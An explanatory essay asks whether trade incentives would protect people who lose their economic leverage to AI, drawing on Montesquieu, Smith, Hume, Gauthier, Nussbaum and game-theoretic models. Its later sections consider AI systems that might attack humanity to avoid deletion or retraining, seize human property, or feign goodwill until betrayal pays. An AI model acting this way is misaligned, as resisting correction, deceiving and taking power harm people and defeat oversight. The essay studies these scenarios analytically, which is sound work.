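# Would market incentives protect humans who lose their bargaining power to AI?

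## The claim that trade protects people, and the future that tests it

Gentle commerce, or *doux commerce*, is the thesis that trade makes people and nations more peaceable and fair. It became popular in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Merchants who hope to sell to each other again next year have a reason to keep their promises, and countries that depend on each other's goods have a reason not to fight. The thesis assumes that each side has something the other wants. Artificial intelligence (AI) may remove that condition. If AI systems, or firms run by them, no longer needed human labour or purchases, most people would have little to offer or withhold. Would markets still give anyone a reason to treat them well?

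### Montesquieu's thesis and its two readings

The classic statement comes from the French jurist Montesquieu, in *Book Twenty* of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748; English edition of 2024). He claims that wherever there is commerce, morals are gentle, because trade acquaints peoples with each other's ways and cures them of prejudice. He also claims that trade inclines nations to peace, because two nations that trade "make themselves reciprocally dependent", one having an interest in buying and the other in selling.

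The claim that trade protects people has two readings, which Cohen (2020) distinguishes by mechanism in *Generalized trust in Taiwan and (as evidence for) Hirschman's doux commerce thesis*. In the incentive reading, which Cohen calls the countervailing forces thesis, people still have dangerous passions, but a calmer desire for gain holds them in check. In the character reading, which Cohen calls *doux commerce* "narrowly understood", trade changes the people themselves. Cohen gives the example of a country that stays out of a war: it may have decided that it would lose too much by fighting, or it may have stopped wanting to fight. The two readings are easy to confuse, and Hirschman, the economist who revived the subject, did so. His *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) separates the effects of commerce on citizens from its effects on rulers, which tells us who changes but not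 why.

While trade continues, the incentive reading and the character reading both predict decent treatment. Once decent treatment is no longer profitable, only the character reading predicts that it will continue. The incentive reading gives no reason to expect this, because the passions remain and the incentive that restrained them is gone.

Montesquieu's best example supports the incentive reading. Book Twenty-One of *The Spirit of Laws* recounts how medieval princes robbed Jewish merchants. King John of England imprisoned Jews to get their wealth, and one man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days before he paid ten thousand marks of silver to save the eighth tooth. Later, in Montesquieu's telling, Jewish merchants invented the letter of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another city, which let them hide and move their wealth. (The invention story is a legend, but the reasoning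 doesn't depend on it.) Princes who plundered now drove the money away, so they had to govern more gently. Montesquieu concludes that people are fortunate when it is in their interest to be humane even though their passions prompt them to be wicked.

The merchants in this story became safer because they gained a better outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. The princes had not become kinder, and the merchants had not become more useful to them. The princes had wanted the merchants' money all along, which was why they pulled the teeth, but being useful protected the merchants very little until they could take their money elsewhere.

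Evidence for the idea that commerce improves people's character is thinner, and some of it is really about incentives. The most detailed eighteenth-century account that Hirschman could find of how this improvement happens is Samuel Ricard's business manual, first published in 1704. Ricard's merchant flees vice, "or at least his demeanor exhibits decency", because he fears for his credit. Such a merchant is safe to deal with while his credit depends on it. Hirschman also presents the opposite thesis, argued by the economist Fred Hirsch in 1976, that markets depend on honesty and restraint inherited from older societies and gradually use up that inheritance.

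Cohen's modern data come from a wave of the World Values Survey, an international poll, in which 41.6% of Taiwanese respondents trusted people of another nationality, against 8.8% of mainland Chinese. Cohen credits Taiwan's long history of small firms selling abroad. Around 1980 its top 500 exporters controlled only 12% of exports, so many small companies probably dealt with foreigners directly. Cohen considers rival explanations, such as civic associations and good government, and finds none of them convincing. But the two places differ in many ways, and the survey measures how people feel about foreigners in an economy that depends on selling to them. It doesn't show how the same people would treat a foreigner who had nothing to buy or sell.

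Montesquieu himself wrote that commerce gives people a sense of "exact justice", which rules out banditry but also the generosity of neglecting one's own interests for someone else's sake. He thought hospitality was rare in commercial countries and common among bandits. A person with a sense of exact justice pays his debts, but it is much less clear what he does for people to whom he owes nothing.

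### Merchants among the strong and the weak

The Atlantic slave trade and the chartered companies (trading corporations with state-granted monopolies, some of which raised armies) are a rough test of the thesis, because the same merchants dealt with people who had bargaining power and people who had none. On the West African coast, European slavers needed African dealers, who could decline to sell. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001), in *The Business of Slaving*, show that in many places, though not everywhere, the Europeans protected their credit through pawnship, a widespread local practice in which people served as security for a debt. They followed local rules with the dealers and shipped the captives to the plantations. The Dutch East India Company's conduct also varied across Asia. Clulow and Mostert, in *The Companies in Asia*, describe it as "utterly subservient" to the authorities in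 Japan, who kept it on a tiny artificial island under constant watch. A 2015 review of *The Company and the Shogun*, Clulow's history of that encounter, adds that the Dutch had to prostrate themselves every year, even though they had formidable warships and Japan had very little at sea. In the Banda islands, the same company wiped out the population and replaced it with slaves. These experienced traders dealt fairly with partners who could refuse or fight, but trade did not stop them from brutalizing people who could do neither.

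Montesquieu held to the thesis despite all this. In the chapter after the one on princes and merchants, he praises the wisdom of nations that let merchant companies govern distant countries, and remarks that voyages to Africa became necessary to supply men for the mines of America. The slave trade troubled some of his countrymen more. *Commerce and Its Discontents*, a study of French economic thought in the period, cites an ode in praise of commerce that stops midway to lament the slave trade as a "commerce odieux". Britain's later abolition of its own slave trade is the obvious case on the other side, since the captives had no business to withdraw.

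### Adam Smith on equality of force

Adam Smith saw that trade could fail to protect people when the other side was much stronger. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that the voyages to America and the East Indies should have been good for everyone, because they let distant peoples relieve each other's wants. But for the natives of the East and West Indies, the gains were "sunk and lost" in dreadful misfortunes. Smith blamed an accident of timing, because the Europeans arrived when their "superiority of force" was so great that they could commit any injustice with impunity.

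Smith thought that only mutual fear could bring independent nations to "some sort of respect for the rights of one another", and that this fear required equal courage and force. Perhaps the natives of those countries would one day grow stronger, or the Europeans weaker, until all were equal. Nothing seemed to him more likely to produce equality of force than the exchange of knowledge and improvements that comes with commerce.

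Montesquieu thought trade protects the weak by making the strong need them, whereas in Smith's passage it protects them by eventually making them dangerous to the strong. Until then, they are unprotected. In *Adam Smith and Equality of Force* (Libertarian Institute, 2026), the economist Daniel Klein concludes that nations must build up their own force, rather than rely on the character of the elites who threaten them, until those elites improve.

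Smith also gives the book's most detailed account of how a trading company treats people it has little use for. In the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, the Dutch reportedly burned any spices from a good harvest that they could not sell in Europe at a satisfactory profit. On islands where they had no settlements, they paid people to strip the young blossoms and leaves from clove and nutmeg trees. Smith writes that the Dutch used "different arts of oppression" to cut the population of several islands nearly to the number needed to grow food for their garrisons and visiting ships, the company's only remaining use for the islanders.

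Smith thought the English company in Bengal was heading the same way, against its own interest. Its main income as ruler was land rent, which would have grown as its subjects prospered, yet it kept thinking like a merchant defending a monopoly. Its officials in India had even less reason to care. Smith says that once an official had gone home with his fortune, it would not matter to him if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Smith declined to blame their characters: "They acted as their situation naturally directed", and their loudest critics would probably have done no better. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the character reading. The Bengal case is also difficult for the incentive reading, because the company had an incentive to treat people well and failed to act on it.

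Smith's argument has two limits that matter when the stronger party is an AI system. First, his passage about fear concerns independent nations, which have no court above them. Liberty Matters' *Adam Smith, State Formation, and the American Revolution* also stresses that Smith thought the growth of markets was good within and among European states but saw "asymmetries of power" causing injustice beyond them. Much therefore depends on whether people and AI systems would live under one enforceable law or face each other more like foreign powers. Second, Smith's hope about knowledge requires the weaker side to be able to use what it learns. People can learn to cast cannon but not to think at the speed of a computer, though they might keep other AI systems that do. If force never evens out, it is unclear whether the weaker side has any claim at all. Smith's friend David Hume thought that we would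 owe powerless creatures kindness but, strictly speaking, no justice.

### What people can withhold

Bargaining power is the ability to get better treatment because the other side would lose something if you refused, left or fought. People today have several sources of it:

- their work, which an employer loses when they quit or strike;
- their custom, meaning their purchases from a firm, which they can take elsewhere;
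- their ownership of land, shares and other things that nobody else may lawfully use without their consent;
- their votes, which can remove a government and change the law;
- their power to disrupt, which runs from blocking a road to armed revolt.

Ownership, votes and the ability to disrupt all depend partly on people's work. Ownership is worth only what courts and police will enforce. Votes count only as long as officials and soldiers respect the result, and officials and soldiers are themselves workers who can refuse an order. Disruption is easier for people whose jobs put them in charge of ports, power stations or payrolls. Anyone who expects shares and votes to protect people after their work has lost its value is therefore assuming that these protections would still function without that work, which may be true but needs a separate argument.

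### A future without human work or custom

In the future that tests this claim, people lose all their leverage as workers and customers. AI systems do every job that anyone would pay for, at a cost below human subsistence (the income a person needs to stay alive). AI-run firms (businesses whose decisions and work are done by AI systems, whoever owns them) sell to one another or to a small number of owners, and everyone else's purchases make no difference to their profits. At the start, people may still have leverage through ownership, votes and the power to disrupt.

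This is a limiting case. Firms today still need workers and customers, and there are serious economic arguments that some demand for human work would persist even alongside much more capable machines. The case is still useful because it removes the mutual need that Montesquieu's incentive depends on, so we can ask what the remaining protections can do.

The future that tests this claim comes in two versions, and arguments that work for one often fail for the other. In the first, a few people own the AI and it does what they tell it, so the powerful party is human. The owners grew up among other people, may have friends and relatives who own nothing, and may want admiration or a clear conscience. If commerce does soften character, it may already have softened theirs. They may also fear each other, which gives them a reason to look for allies. The danger is that they no longer depend on anyone's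 cooperation, including that of the clerks and guards every earlier elite has needed.

If the AI systems instead act for themselves, pursuing goals that no person gave them or can revise, their former owners hold title to things they can't defend, like everyone else. The character reading also loses its basis, because the eighteenth-century writers were describing what trade does to human beings. An AI system's dispositions come largely from how its developers trained it, and a long record of honest dealing might show only that honesty was profitable. In intermediate cases, shareholders might legally own an AI-run firm but be unable to understand its decisions or reverse them.

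### Being paid, being left alone and being robbed

People who argue about this future often have different fears in mind. One is that humans would no longer be paid. Another is that AI systems or their owners would rob or harm them through expropriation (taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment), eviction or killing. A condition between these two gets less attention. People could be left alone, with nobody hiring them, selling to them or taking what they have.

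Losing bargaining power in the market directly affects pay, because a firm won't bid for a worker it gains nothing from, even if it has no hostility toward that worker. Robbery happens only if the weaker side also holds something worth taking, such as land, energy or a legal claim on income, and the gain from taking it outweighs the harm to the robber. That harm includes resistance and retaliation, and may include the loss of third parties' confidence that they won't be robbed next. So even if AI doesn't need people, it doesn't follow that AI will rob them. The argument that robbery is bad for business, even if correct, doesn't show that people would still earn a wage.

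Being left alone also isn't always enough to live on. A family with a farm and a well might manage, but a family in a rented flat with no wages and no shares could go hungry even if no one broke a contract or took anything from them.

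## Whether justice is owed to those who cannot resist or contribute

A family that has lost its wages and bargaining power might still claim a right to something from whoever owns everything. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right exists when the weaker side can neither harm nor benefit the stronger. David Hume made the best-known argument that it doesn't.

### Hume's powerless creatures

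In *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals* (the part on morals first appeared in 1751), Hume imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property that we had to respect. They would have to give up anything we wanted at once. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he writes, and only our compassion would restrain us.

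Hume uses "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promises. He argues that these rules exist only because they are useful, and that we are no longer obliged to follow them when they stop doing any good. He supports this by imagining cases where they would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, or if we all cared about our neighbours as much as ourselves, we wouldn't need to divide things into mine and yours. At the other extreme, people starving in a besieged city may take food without asking whose it is, and a good man who ends up among ruffians may grab any sword within reach.

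Hume treats the powerless creatures as one more case of this kind. He argues that mistreating them would never cause us any inconvenience, so rules against it would be "totally useless". But a rule against robbing the creatures would be very useful to them. Hume's conclusion follows only if what counts is usefulness to the stronger side, or to members of a society that the creatures can't join. He seems to mean the second, since he says that society "supposes a degree of equality".

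The creatures Hume describes may be quite productive, since they obey orders and presumably work. But they cannot make anyone suffer consequences for mistreating them, so Hume ties justice to force, as Smith does when he discusses mutual fear. In this account, being useful does not stop them from being slaves.

Turning to real cases, Hume thinks our relation to animals is "plainly" of this kind. He writes that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and that Europeans threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1979) takes Hume to mean that questions of justice don't arise between Europeans and Indians. But the words "tempted us to imagine" suggest that the Europeans overestimated the gap and wronged people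 to whom they owed justice.

Hume says that men in many nations reduce women to slavery, and that men acting together are strong enough to keep this up. But he thinks women can usually "break the confederacy" through their social skill and charm, and so come to share men's rights. His account is patronising, but it describes a real way for a weaker group to gain protection, by dividing the stronger group without matching its strength.

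A few lines later Hume gives what amounts to his own version of gentle commerce. When separate societies start dealing with each other for mutual convenience and advantage, "the boundaries of justice still grow larger". He describes only growth, but by the same reasoning the boundaries should shrink again if one side stopped benefiting.

### Gauthier's bargain

Contractarianism is the view that moral rules get their authority from an agreement that self-interested people would have reason to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls Gauthier's theory the most complete and influential contemporary one of this type. His theory bases morality on mutual advantage, and whether a person has something to contribute is decisive.

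The argument starts with people who want to satisfy their own preferences as fully as possible and take no interest in each other's welfare. Such people often do badly when each does what is best for himself. In Gauthier's example, several factory owners all discharge waste into the air because that is cheapest for each of them, although the pollution costs them more in total than clean disposal would. Each owner could gain from a suitable agreement to stop, so each has a reason to want one.

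The next step is to settle the terms. Each party compares the least it would accept, which is what it gets with no deal, with the most it could hope for, which is everything left after the others get just enough to take part. Its relative concession is the share of that range it gives up:

relative concession = (most it could hope for − what it gets) ÷ (most it could hope for − what it gets with no deal)

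Gauthier argues that rational bargainers will choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose Ann can produce 10 alone, Ben can produce 4 alone, and together they can produce 20. Cooperation adds 6, so Ann could hope for up to 16 and Ben for up to 10. If Ann gets 13 and Ben gets 7, each concedes half of the 6 they could have gained, and any other division of the 20 would make one of them concede more.

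Another problem is cheating, since a factory does best by polluting in secret once the others have stopped. Hume called someone who reasons this way a "sensible knave" and admitted that it would be hard to find an answer such a person would accept. Gauthier answers that people disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves can win trust and enter profitable arrangements, so it is rational to become that sort of person. Many philosophers doubt that this argument works.

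Even if it works, it protects only people whose cooperation is worth having. Suppose Ann acquires machines and can now produce 100 alone, while Ben still produces 4, and together they would produce 104. Cooperation adds nothing, so the range in the formula shrinks to zero and they have nothing to bargain over. In Gauthier's account, no question of distributive justice then arises between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that it is rational to include only those who can both benefit and return benefits.

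Gauthier acknowledged this in his book *Morals by Agreement*. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes his passage about disabled people whose care costs more than they could ever produce. He wrote that speaking of enabling them to live productive lives "conceals an issue which, understandably, no one wants to face".

So far nothing stops Ann from taking Ben's 4 as well. Gauthier had already faced this problem in his 1979 essay, with a story about two islands. The Purple People have an ideally just and comfortable society. The Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and find that they could kill them all and take their island, with no serious retaliation possible. One party of Purples, which Gauthier calls the Hobbists, proposes to do this.

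Gauthier was sure that this would be wrong, even if the Purples felt nothing for the Greens. But he couldn't derive that conclusion from mutual advantage alone. He needed an extra rule about the starting point, which he called a Lockean proviso after the philosopher John Locke. He conceded that without it he saw "no defense against the Hobbist".

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) added the proviso to the theory. It forbids taking advantage, which Gauthier defines as bettering yourself by worsening someone else's situation, and it applies before any bargaining begins. Under the proviso, Ann must leave Ben his 4. The self-interested reason to accept it is that people won't reliably keep agreements that grew out of coercion. That reason doesn't apply to Ann, because she doesn't need an agreement from Ben, or to the Purples, who don't need one from the Greens.

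### When people are the weaker species

If AI systems came to outmatch people in the way Hume describes, people would be the rational creatures too weak to make others feel the effects of their resentment, though most readers of his passage probably picture themselves as the stronger species. People would keep their homes and savings only with the AI systems' permission. Even a family that lived undisturbed for decades would, in Hume's terms, have no property rights against those systems.

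Gauthier's theory gives a similar result by different reasoning. An AI-run firm that gains nothing from human workers or customers is in Ann's position. People might reply that they have already contributed, since human work and writing made AI possible. Gauthier allows something like this for the old, who "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity". But younger workers have a selfish reason to honour that claim, because they expect to be old one day and want their successors to look after them. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system, which will never become human. A rich owner will grow old, but with enough machines he won't need younger people to look after him.

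Imagining ourselves as the weaker party challenges theories that make justice depend on power. Someone who accepted Hume's conclusion that we owe no justice to creatures too weak to resist us may find it hard to believe that her own rights would vanish if something stronger came along. If they wouldn't, her rights never depended on strength, and she should reconsider what she owes to animals too. I think this is a good argument against such theories, but it works on people who can imagine being weak and who care about consistency, and a stronger party might do neither.

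### Nussbaum on dependence

Nussbaum rejects an assumption she finds throughout the social contract tradition, that justice begins among people of roughly equal power and ability. This assumption determines who counts before any bargaining starts. She finds traces of it even in the work of John Rawls, the political philosopher who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Rawls still treats the choosers as fully cooperating members of society, so he considers people with severe mental disabilities only as an afterthought.

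One of Nussbaum's examples is Sesha Kittay, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and hugs her parents, but will never walk, talk or read. Nussbaum thinks a decent society owes Sesha care as a citizen, regardless of what she can produce. She adds that such lives are continuous with everyone else's, since people are the independent bargainers of contract theory for only part of their lives. We begin as dependent children, many of us end as dependent old people, and illness can make us helpless in between.

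Nussbaum's alternative is the capabilities approach, which starts from things that every citizen should be able to do and be, such as having good health, moving about safely, forming attachments and taking part in politics. People have a claim to these because of their dignity as needy and social animals. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum extended the argument to other species. She thinks animals, too, have a dignity that deserves respect, and that we owe them more than compassion. If she is right, people who could neither work nor fight would still have all of these claims.

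Nussbaum recognises that a self-interested stronger party might not honour them. She begins her lecture with a question from the writer Michael Bérubé, whose son Jamie has Down syndrome: even if we can imagine a society that supports people like Jamie, why would we create it? She answers that we will do it only out of attachment to justice and love of others, not for gain in any narrow economic sense. This gives a purely selfish party no reason to do it.

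She does have evidence that people sometimes act on such motives. In 1892, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the exclusion of a boy with a mental disability from the public schools of Cambridge. In 1972, federal courts required public schools in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., to educate mentally disabled children, and in 1975 Congress gave such children an enforceable right to schooling. These changes are hard to explain as a response to growth in the children's economic value. But unlike a species alone against a stronger one, the children had parents and advocates who could vote and sue, and courts that could make school boards obey.

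### Attempts to include the weak through self-interest

Some contractarians have tried to show that mutual advantage protects more people than Gauthier thought. Such an argument could reassure someone worried about a selfish stronger party.

One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Lawrence Becker, is insurance. Anyone might become disabled, so everyone has a reason to pay into a scheme that gives decent care to whoever needs it. But people who know they are healthy have less reason to pay the same premium as people who are already disabled, so the scheme works best when nobody knows who will need it. An AI system will never need human food or medicine, so it would face no such uncertainty, and a secure owner would face little.

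Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers instead emphasise trust. Cooperation is easier when people trust each other, and a disabled person who relies on a carer without constant suspicion helps to create that trust. This may well be true among people who live and work together. But the Purples have no common life with the Greens that trust could improve, so this argument gives them no reason to spare the Greens.

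The third proposal relies on someone else's affection. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she promises not to harm his dog. Jane, who wants Bob's cooperation, now has a selfish reason to leave the dog alone. The philosopher Andrew Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can in this general spirit require decent treatment for many animals. (He is not the Cohen who wrote about trust in Taiwan.)

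Humans without bargaining power could still be protected if some powerful owners or AI systems cared about them and others needed the cooperation of those who cared. Even the indifferent ones would then have a reason not to harm them. But these humans would have something like the security of a well-loved pet. If Jane needs Bob's cooperation, she has a reason not to harm his dog, and she loses that reason if Bob stops caring about the dog or she no longer needs him. Parties to a social contract may also protect only the animals they like, and only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

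### Duties to every rational being

In the Kantian tradition, the duty to respect persons doesn't depend on a bargain. Contractualists, who represent the modern form of this tradition, hold that rationality requires us to respect persons, and that moral principles must therefore be ones we can justify to each person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another entry in the encyclopedia describes a version in which we must treat people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. A person can reasonably reject a principle that allows others to rob or starve her, whether or not she has anything to sell.

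Hume's creatures can reason, so on this view we would owe them justice. If rational beings owe each other justice because they are rational, the duty would bind a rational AI system as well as a human owner. The view gives people like Sesha a less secure claim to justice. Nussbaum objects that Kantian theories tie personhood too closely to rationality, which makes it hard to include animals or people with severe mental disabilities. Ordinary adults would pass any test of reason that Kantians have proposed, but a much more capable system might not draw the line where we do.

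A bolder Kantian could argue that if reason itself requires respect for persons, a sufficiently rational AI system might recognize this duty and act on it, even without being trained to. The moral argument would then also be a reassuring prediction about how such systems would behave.

Whether a rational AI would respect the rights of humans who cannot resist or contribute depends on what rationality is. Gauthier uses the word for skill at getting whatever you prefer, so a rational agent in his sense can be brilliant and entirely indifferent to others. He claims that every defence he has seen of a richer conception, on which reason obliges you to weigh everyone's preferences, implicitly relies on moral ideas. He admits that he is stating this dogmatically, and a Kantian needn't accept it. But even if the Kantian is right about reason, an AI that knew its duty might not act on it, as people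 often don't. It could presumably follow an argument for human rights, and explain it to others, while pursuing a goal that gave the conclusion no weight.

### Humanity in place of justice

Hume also allows a more hopeful reading. He says that the laws of humanity would still bind us to treat the powerless creatures gently, so perhaps kindness could protect them where justice can't. Later in the same book, he gives reasons to take human kindness seriously. We flinch at other people's pain and are moved even by characters in a play. He asks whether anyone out walking would step as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement.

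Hume's account of sympathy also raises doubts about his treatment of the creatures. He argues that we approve of what is useful to society even when we gain nothing from it, because we care somewhat about other people's happiness. A sympathetic observer who could see the creatures suffer should therefore approve of a firm rule protecting them, and it is not obvious why she should settle for occasional mercy.

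Unlike a pure argument about duty, this reading predicts that people with nothing to fear will often be kind anyway. But Hume himself limits the prediction. He expects us to prefer other people's good when no private interest conflicts with it. A walker sacrifices nothing by avoiding someone's toes, but giving up land or energy that you could use is a real sacrifice. He also says that sympathy is much fainter toward people far away. In his own example of the American Indians, Europeans with overwhelming power abandoned humanity as well as justice.

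Hume claims that nobody "who wears a human heart" could be wholly indifferent to others' welfare. This covers human owners of AI, but not necessarily AI systems. Those systems learn from human writing, and developers can train them to treat people considerately, so they might end up with something that works like human concern for others. They also might not, and we can learn much about this only by experimenting on the systems themselves.

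### A duty is not a prediction

Each of these arguments can succeed as moral philosophy and still leave the weak unprotected. Gauthier's islands are the clearest example. He was certain that the Purples must not kill the Greens, but he could find nothing in the Purples' interests to stop them. Nussbaum and the Kantians explain better why the killing would be wrong, but a Hobbist who agreed with them completely would still have the ships to take the island and would still gain by taking it.

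To predict that the strong will keep a duty, we need to know what would motivate them to keep it, as well as why it is right. They might care about the people they could harm, or about being just. A court or a rival might be able to punish them, or they might profit from keeping the duty. The incentive reading of gentle commerce relies on the profit motive.

If AI-run firms had no selfish reason to respect people, it wouldn't follow that the firms were entitled to rob them, or that the firms' makers and owners had no duty to prevent it. Any protection would have to come from something other than the firms' own interests.

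## When a stronger party gains more from trading than from taking

Even a purely selfish party will not rob a trading partner if it expects to gain more from future trade than from the robbery. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that comparison exact, so we can calculate how little the weaker party could offer before robbery becomes the better choice.

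### The trade-or-take inequality

Suppose the stronger party earns g from trade in each period and values a gain next period at a fraction d of the same gain now. If trade continues indefinitely, its value today to the stronger party is g + dg + d²g + … = g/(1 − d).

The stronger party could instead seize what the weaker one owns, which is worth S to it. Seizing costs C, which covers weapons, damage and the risk of losing the fight. It may also frighten onlookers into withdrawing their money or refusing to deal, and this loss of third-party confidence costs the robber R. Seizure puts an end to trade. A selfish party will therefore keep trading if

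g/(1 − d) ≥ S − C − R

Suppose g is 10, d is 0.9, S is 80, C is 20 and R is 0. Trade is then worth 100 and seizure 60, so the stronger party trades. If machines take over most of what the weaker party used to do, so that g falls to 1, and better weapons cut C to 5, trade is worth only 10 and seizure 75. The stronger party will then keep trading only if R is at least 65, and whether onlookers would care that much depends largely on how property law works.

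The fall in g is the main reason seizure becomes worth more than trade. If g had stayed at 10, trade would have been worth 100 and seizure only 75, even with the cheaper weapons. With g at 1, trade is worth only 10, and seizure would have been worth 60 even at the old cost.

The result also depends on the stronger party's patience. With the original numbers, it gains more from trading than from taking only if d is at least about 0.83. An owner who expects a rival to overthrow him next year has a low d, and so does an AI system that expects its developer to replace it.

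The same inequality determines when the stronger party would switch from trading to taking. Waiting one more period brings in g but delays the loot, which reduces its value by a tenth when d is 0.9. If the loot is worth 60, the stronger party should wait as long as trade brings in at least 6 per period. So even if it foresees the end of useful trade, it has no reason to attack early. It can trade honestly for years and turn on its partner when g falls below 6, and until then its conduct would look just like real goodwill.

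The assumption that seizure ends the gains from the relationship fails if the stronger party can enslave the weaker one. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an essay on the economics of AI labour, cites a finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by between 39% and 86%, but adds that unfree labour was often "immensely profitable" for the masters, who kept the proceeds while everyone else got poorer. In the first example, forced work that brought in 5 per period after the guards' wages would add 50 to the value of seizure, raising it to 110, compared with 100 from trading. People whose work is worth nothing are at least safe from this, since nobody gains by enslaving them.

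### Leaving people alone

The stronger party's third option is neglect. It gains nothing this way, but neglect is still its best option when g is 0 and S is less than C. For example, if S is 3 and C is 5, it would lose 2 by taking, so a selfish party would leave the weaker one alone.

Their peace depends on S staying low, and S measures what their property is worth to the taker, not to them. Even Gauthier's destitute Greens had an island worth taking. Poor grazing land may be worth nothing to an AI-run firm now but a good deal once the firm needs somewhere to put solar panels. The cost of seizure can also fall. Sending bailiffs to a million small households is expensive, but a firm with enough robots might seize their property cheaply. Either change could lead a firm that had ignored these people to rob them, even if its attitude toward them stayed the same.

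### A game between humans and AI systems

In the inequality, only one side can attack, but *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), models a game in which both can. The players are humanity and AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning they might defeat humanity but might also lose.

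Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the company. The system can't achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to disable humanity first. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

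| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an opponent that also attacks yields 1,000 instead of 0. So both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own move.

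Only the order of the payoffs matters in the prisoner's dilemma, but that order depends on some strong assumptions. The winner must gain a lot from what the loser would have used, and striking must be better than defending. Salib and Goldstein chose this game partly because it is the hardest case to solve. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) models the same situation as an assurance game, in which both sides gain more from cooperating than from dominating and only need to trust each other. It argues that they have little basis for trust at present, because developers can't see what their systems are aiming at and the systems have no reason to think humans care about their welfare.

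Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not end the dilemma, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would help. With the payoffs above, such a right could make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. But if a one-sided attack brought humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience as good as rebellion for the AIs, which would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. Humans would also always be tempted to take the right back, since any gain for the AIs would be a loss for humans.

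### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts. An AI system might, for example, offer a new vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, each side does best by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back, so neither makes the deal. If a court will make defaulters pay, both sides deliver, and each gains 3 units in their model.

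A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, and the two sides can repeat such deals, whereas a successful attack happens only once. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the prize for a one-sided attack.

Contracts need two other rights to support them. An AI system must be able to own property, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It must also be able to sue people who damage it under tort law, or a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted his terms.

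These rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Lasting trade becomes an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because they think giving something up before they have to would signal that humans mean to cooperate.

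The figure of 1,667 deals depends on valuing a gain in the distant future as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote and say that discounting would generally just mean more deals are needed. But discounting limits the total value of any number of deals. At 3 per deal, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor from one deal to the next. That exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.99, the series is worth only 300.

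How patient both sides must be for trading to beat taking depends on how often they trade. If each side gained 3 every day, trading would beat taking as long as both valued next year's gains at a little over 80% of this year's, which is fairly ordinary patience. If each side gained 3 every year, both would have to value a gain a century away at more than 94% of the same gain today. The payoffs are schematic, so neither calculation is a forecast. But they show that repetition alone isn't enough, and that trade has to bring in a lot, quickly, compared with what there is to steal.

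Salib and Goldstein also point out that cooperation requires a game with no known end. In a known last round, each side would rather attack for a payoff of 5,000 than cooperate for another 3. Each would expect the other to attack then and would try to strike one round earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round, back to the first. If everyone knew the year in which human work would become worthless, peace might break down long before then. The danger arises because both sides can attack, and a party with nothing to fear from the other could safely wait.

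### If human work loses its value

Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal won't protect people who have nothing to sell. In that case, they write, "Private law rights will generate no human safety", and an AI system's best strategy is again to seize what humans own. People could sell land and other resources, but only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted. After that, the proposal depends on human work, which Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep valuable for longer than most people expect.

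Their argument against a bare right not to be deleted would also apply to protections for humans if AIs became the stronger side. They distrust that right because it is a gift from the stronger side to the weaker, and the stronger side would gain by taking it back. A promise by AI-run firms to respect the property of people with nothing to trade would be the same kind of gift. The more those people owned, the more the firms would gain by breaking the promise.

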